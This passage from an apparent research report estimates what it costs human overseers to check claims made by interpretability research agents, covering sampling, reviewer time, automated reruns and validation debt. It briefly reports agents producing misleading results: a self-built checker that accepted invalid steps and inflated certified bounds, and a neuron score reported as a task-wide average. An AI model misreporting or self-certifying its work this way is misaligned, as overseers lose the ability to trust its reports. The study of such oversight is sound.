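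The most reliable check is a measurement rather than an opinion. Anyone can set the "Texas" features to zero and measure the probability of "Austin", or rerun CHIVE's prompt edits, and the result doesn't depend on whether they trust the agent. Someone still has to judge whether the experiment tests the claim. Model judges are weakest here, since they agreed with people much less about experimental plans than about answers they could compare with a reference. Swap-invariance needs no judge, but it scores only how attention heads are grouped.

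Testing the checker on known cases also helps. Barez and colleagues suggest running automated systems on features whose explanations are already known and publishing the error rate with every new finding. An auditor could test a checker of mechanism claims in the same way, by mixing in reports with a deliberate error, such as a claimed intervention that never ran, and counting how many it catches. Barez and colleagues also suggest that human experts review a random sample of explanations, perhaps 5%, without knowing which ones the automated checks flagged. Otherwise the experts might just follow the flags.

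Barez and colleagues would treat an automated explanation as a hypothesis until it passes a causal or human check. By that standard, a Dallas report that only other models had approved would still be a hypothesis, however many approved it.

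## What does checking cost human overseers?

A language model can label an attribution graph for less than a dollar, but a person still has to decide whether to believe the labels. At current prices, the time people spend on that decision accounts for almost all the cost of a trustworthy claim.

### The price of producing a claim

Patel and colleagues paid about $0.05 to label a heavily pruned graph of 40 to 80 features, and about $0.60 to label a graph of about 585 features. For the larger graph, GPT-5 mini used 728,000 input tokens and 214,000 output tokens. The cost grows roughly in proportion to the number of features.

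The experts in *DECODE* (2026), a study of faults in machine-written feature labels, earned $70 an hour. A trained reader needs one to two hours for a graph, which at that rate would cost $70 to $140, more than a hundred times the price of labelling the larger graph by machine.

Agents that run experiments cost more than a fixed pipeline, but still very little. HyVE, the agent Khan and colleagues built, explained a planted circuit for $0.40 to $1.76, depending on the language model. The higher figure would pay for about a minute and a half of an expert's time, but it covers only a draft that nobody has checked.

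### Searching a thousand graphs

One way to save time is to have people read only the graphs most likely to be interesting. Patel and colleagues tried this in four steps:

1. They took 1,000 short passages from Wikipedia and had Gemma-2 2B predict the next word of each.
2. Their pipeline labelled the graphs. They pruned these as heavily as the $0.05 graphs, so the labels cost roughly $50 in total.
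3. GPT-5.4 scored each graph from 1 to 10 on five counts: hidden intermediate concepts, parallel routes to the answer, abstract features, an unexpected mechanism, and anything else notable.
4. The researchers used the scores to pick ten graphs to read themselves, and found two of them interesting.

In one of the two graphs, the passage was about a highway that "begins to follow the North", and the model continued with "Fork" and then "of the Flathead River". Features for rivers were active although the passage didn't mention water. Patel and colleagues take this as a sign of planning. The river features may instead supply the meaning that "Fork" needs here, and only an intervention would show whether the prediction depends on them. In the other graph, the model had to name the Academy Award category a film had won, and separate groups of features for animation, documentary and other categories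 were active at once.

Reading ten graphs at one to two hours each would take 10 to 20 hours, or 5 to 10 hours per interesting graph. Reading all 1,000 would take 1,000 to 2,000 hours. The search saves most of that reading time, but it could have missed many interesting graphs.

Before running the pipeline, Patel and colleagues kept only passages where the model's top prediction matched the real next word and had a probability of at most 0.8. This excluded all graphs of the model's mistakes and of its very confident predictions. An overseer would probably want to see the mistakes first.

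GPT-5.4 also judged the graphs from the names of the groups and descriptions of the most influential features, without seeing the edges between them. It was told to score a mechanism low when its groups were the ones a person would guess. A graph with ordinary labels and a strange path between them would therefore probably get a low score, as would a graph whose labels looked obvious but were wrong.

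Nobody has reported reading a sample of the 990 rejected graphs, so the number of interesting ones is unknown. If 1% were interesting, the search found two interesting graphs and missed about ten. Reading 50 of the rejected graphs at random would take 50 to 100 hours. Even if none of the 50 were interesting, as many as 6% of the rejected graphs, or nearly 60, could still be.

### How much people check by hand

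In most studies, people check a small part of what the machine produced. The table below shows what they checked in six studies.

Studies that collect more human judgments usually use simpler questions. In *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in an image-generation model, annotators compared an image with the version produced after an intervention and answered one fixed question about the pair.

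Researchers in other fields also check samples of agents' work. In *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), an agent tunes optimisation software and explains why its changes work. Experts reviewed 60 of the explanations. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), agents screen papers and extract results for a meta-analysis of how well people and AI work together. Its developers reviewed 30 papers at each of three steps.

| Study | What people checked | Who checked |
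|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, planted circuits | 17 of 163 components, as explained by four models | Two raters |
| Khan and colleagues, earlier round | 110 of 326 notes from two models | Two raters |
| Khan and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | All ten components, as explained by three models | Three raters |
| Patel and colleagues | 10 of 1,000 graphs | The researchers |
| *The Story is Not the Science* | All 30 interpretability projects | One expert per project |
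| *DifFRACT* | 4,099 pairs of images | Three annotators for 1,524 pairs, one for the rest |
| *Beyond the Black Box* | 60 explanations | Experts |
| *AutoAnalysis* | 30 papers at each of three steps | The developers |

The percentages aren't directly comparable because the checks had different purposes. Khan and colleagues used their raters to test whether the model judges were reliable, then relied on those judges for the whole benchmark. Their raters could also see the right answer, which makes checking much faster than it would be for a new claim.

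### How long a check takes

The best timings of human checking in interpretability come from *The Story is Not the Science*. To test the evaluation agent MechEvalAgent, three experts reviewed the 30 projects using the same checklists as the agent. They also reran the code and tried the findings on new inputs or models.

| Type of project | Average time per review |
|---|---|
| Agent replicating a published finding | 1.0 hour |
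| Agent exploring an open question | 2.3 hours |
| Code by human researchers | 3.35 hours |

The experts averaged 2.2 hours per project overall, or about 66 hours for all 30 projects. Nobody measured how much a second reviewer's time would have differed.

The one-hour figure comes closest to measuring how long people take to check circuit claims, because the replications included well-known component circuits such as the greater-than circuit. But it covers a whole project rather than a single claim, and the published answer was available for comparison. No published study appears to have timed people checking an agent's claim about an attribution graph, and Khan and colleagues don't report how long their raters took.

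Evidence from other fields is also thin. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026), three experts compared pairs of plans and code for testing AI agents. After two hours of training each, they took an average of 68 minutes per case. Choosing the better of two plans is easier than deciding whether a claim is true.

Open-ended research takes longer to judge. Kirgis and colleagues say that each expert needed days to review an agent's paper, which is one reason they studied only two papers.

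The largest estimate comes from Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*. They told groups of agents to make progress in optimisation and physical science, and within weeks had material for 45 papers and eight experimental programmes. Reviewing all 53 would take one person about 160 working days, assuming three days for each. They call this figure rough and probably too low. They had not yet checked all the material, but found no major scientific error in the part they had checked.

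The length of a claim doesn't reliably predict how long it takes to check. According to *Managing Verification Debt* (2026), the time depends on how new the claim is, what evidence exists, what the reviewer knows, and the consequences of a mistake. "The model reaches Austin through Texas" is a short claim, but testing it properly takes several interventions and controls.

*A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) argues that the tasks most worth handing to research agents also tend to be the hardest to check. The Dallas prompt is therefore a poor test of how much work an agent saves in reading attribution graphs. A person can quickly check its short, familiar mechanism, but gains little from having an agent explain it. An agent would help more with a graph of a long conversation, where the reviewer doesn't know what to expect.

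### Hours per correct claim

A simple model shows how the agent's accuracy affects the cost of checking. Suppose a share p of the agent's claims is true. Checking one takes t hours. The check passes a true claim with probability s and a false one with probability f. The reviewer spends t hours on every claim, but only a share p × s are both true and accepted, so

hours per correct accepted claim = t / (p × s)

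share of accepted claims that are true = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

As an example with invented numbers, suppose 60% of claims are true (p = 0.6), each takes 1.5 hours to check (t = 1.5), and the reviewer accepts 90% of true claims (s = 0.9) and 20% of false ones (f = 0.2). Checking 100 claims then takes 150 hours, and the reviewer accepts 54 true claims and 8 false ones. That is about 2.8 hours per true claim accepted, and 87% of the accepted claims are true.

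The table changes one part of the example at a time, again with invented numbers.

| Case | p | t | s | f | Hours per correct accepted claim | Accepted claims that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 2.8 | 87% |
| Better agent | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 2.1 | 95% |
| Poor agent | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 16.7 | 33% |
| Hurried reviewer | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 70% |
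| Two reviewers, both must accept | 0.6 | 3.0 | 0.81 | 0.04 | 6.2 | 97% |

The range of p in the table is realistic. On the Llama-3-8B circuit, raters judged between one and eight of HyVE's ten notes fully correct, depending on the language model. In *Beyond the Black Box*, the experts found that the evidence supported 45 of the 60 explanations, contradicted nine, and was insufficient for the other six. With a poor agent, the reviewer spends nearly all the time rejecting claims, and even after careful checking, more of the accepted claims are false than true.

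Spending more on the agent can therefore save money overall. Raising p from 0.6 to 0.8 saves about 0.7 hours per correct claim, or $49 at $70 an hour, enough for more than 25 extra HyVE runs on a planted circuit. But extra runs help only if they make the agent's claims more accurate, which they won't do if they all share the same mistake.

A hurried reviewer looks efficient when measured by hours per correct claim, because that measure ignores the false claims the reviewer lets through. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* says errors are most likely to enter research done with agents when a tired researcher quickly approves a plausible result. Gusev and Bernal Neira add that a signature looks the same to outsiders whether or not anyone did the review.

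Nobody has measured s and f for mechanism claims. The review of the 30 projects gives a rough hint about f. The experts and MechEvalAgent together found 138 problems, and the experts missed 51 of them (37%), although some of those 51 may not be real problems. With f = 0.37 in the starting example, only 78% of the accepted claims would be true. The model also assumes that the two reviewers' mistakes are independent, so if both tend to accept the same plausible errors, the second reviewer adds less than the table suggests.

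### Validation debt

Goodfire uses the term "validation debt" for results that agents produce faster than people can review them. In the starting example, a team's agents write 100 claims a week, which would take 150 hours to review. One full-time reviewer gets through about 27 claims in a 40-hour week, so the backlog grows by about 73 claims every week.

Goodfire distinguishes deep debt from shallow debt. Software agents can create deep debt by writing an application so complex that people need more help from agents to understand or change it. Research agents create shallow debt, because researchers can still work on related questions when an experiment hasn't been reviewed.

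The harm from skipping review stays small only while nobody builds on the unreviewed result. Feature labels are a risk because other people and agents reuse them. If an agent labels a feature "Texas" when it really represents court rulings, and the label goes into a shared database, the feature will be mislabeled in every later graph that contains it. An agent that saves its findings for later sessions can also carry its own mistakes forward.

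Goodfire considers human checking the main bottleneck to running more experiments with agents. In the talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chenhao Tan said that in 2025 the bottleneck moved from running experiments to reviewing and trusting the agents that run them. Haklay and colleagues call manual evaluation a "substantial scalability bottleneck", so they looked for a score that needs no human judgement. These are the impressions of people who build such systems, and none of them measured how much time checking takes in their own work.

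Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a survey in which Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech asked 637 American and British scientists about their use of AI. Among those whose work AI speeds up, 46% spend over a quarter of the time they save checking its output. Most of them therefore still save time overall, at least by their own estimates.

But checking is the main bottleneck only when the agent's work is good enough to be worth checking. Kirgis and colleagues' experts rejected both papers after days of review. Faster review would have saved them time, but the agents would still have needed to do better research.

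### Ways to spend less time, and what they give up

The easiest improvement is a record that a person can follow, such as a well-organised notebook. Kirgis and colleagues' agents did the hard part by writing a script to reproduce every result, but they left the code in a sprawling set of folders and wrote papers that one expert found "impossible to quickly distill". The reviews of the 30 projects also suggest that a standard format helps. Agents' projects came with a plan, code, a guide to the code and a report, and took less time to review than human researchers' repositories. The human projects were also larger, so the format may explain only part of the difference.

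A clear record shows only what the agent chose to do, not which controls it left out, and a reviewer may trust a tidy notebook too readily.

Automatic reruns save more time. MechEvalAgent usually took under 30 minutes to check an agent's project and about an hour to check a human's. Its developers suggest that people look more closely where its repeated runs disagree. But automatic reruns lose human judgement about what results mean, and MechEvalAgent missed 20 of the problems that the experts found. In a project about instructions in several languages, for example, the agent being checked reported a neuron's support score of +0.13 as if it were an average across the whole task. The score came from translation alone, which only the human reviewer noticed.

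The test can also be wrong. Gusev and Bernal Neira's agents built a program to check bounds on optimisation problems and reported certified bounds for 269 of 289 models. Another agent later audited the checker and found that it had accepted steps it should have rejected. After repairs, the agents certified 203. If an agent writes both the claim and the test, someone should read the test even when the claim passes.

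An automatic check can still reduce the reviewer's work as a first filter. Suppose it passes 90% of true claims and half of false ones (these numbers are also invented). Of the 100 claims in the starting example, 74 reach the reviewer, who spends 111 hours and accepts about 49 true claims and four false ones. Review time per accepted true claim falls from 2.8 to 2.3 hours, and 92% of accepted claims are true. However, the filter also rejects about five true claims that the reviewer would have accepted. If it passes all eight false claims that the reviewer would have accepted without it, only 86% of accepted claims are true.

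Sampling takes even less work, because the reviewer checks only some of the claims. It works best when the sample doesn't favour good results. *Beyond the Black Box* chose explanations by a fixed rule that ignored how well the agent had performed. If that sample is treated as a simple random one, 45 supported out of 60 implies a true rate between roughly 64% and 86%. Patel and colleagues' ten graphs can't support a similar estimate, because they were selected using GPT-5.4's scores.

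Small samples also leave a lot of uncertainty about the error rate. *AutoAnalysis* describes its own review as a sanity check rather than a formal study of reliability. The system's audit agent found no wrong mean, standard deviation or sample size in 30 papers, but that result is still consistent with errors in as many as one paper in ten. Reviewers can use a sample to estimate how often the agent is wrong, but not to identify which of the unread claims are wrong. That may be acceptable for thousands of feature labels, but not for a single claim that decides whether a company releases a model.

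*DECODE* tries to reduce the number of features an expert has to check. Software picks a small share of the features for the expert to inspect, then extends the expert's judgements to the rest. Those other labels are predictions, and they will repeat any mistake the expert makes on an influential example.

Reviewers can also save time by answering narrower questions. *DifFRACT*'s annotators chose from a fixed list of answers without knowing which intervention had produced the image, and they agreed closely (Cohen's kappa of 0.71 to 0.80). Khan and colleagues' raters agreed much less on whether an agent's planned experiment would test its hypothesis. For the Dallas claim, a reviewer could quickly answer "Did the model name Sacramento after the swap?" for hundreds of prompts, but someone would still have to decide whether the swap is a good test of the claim.
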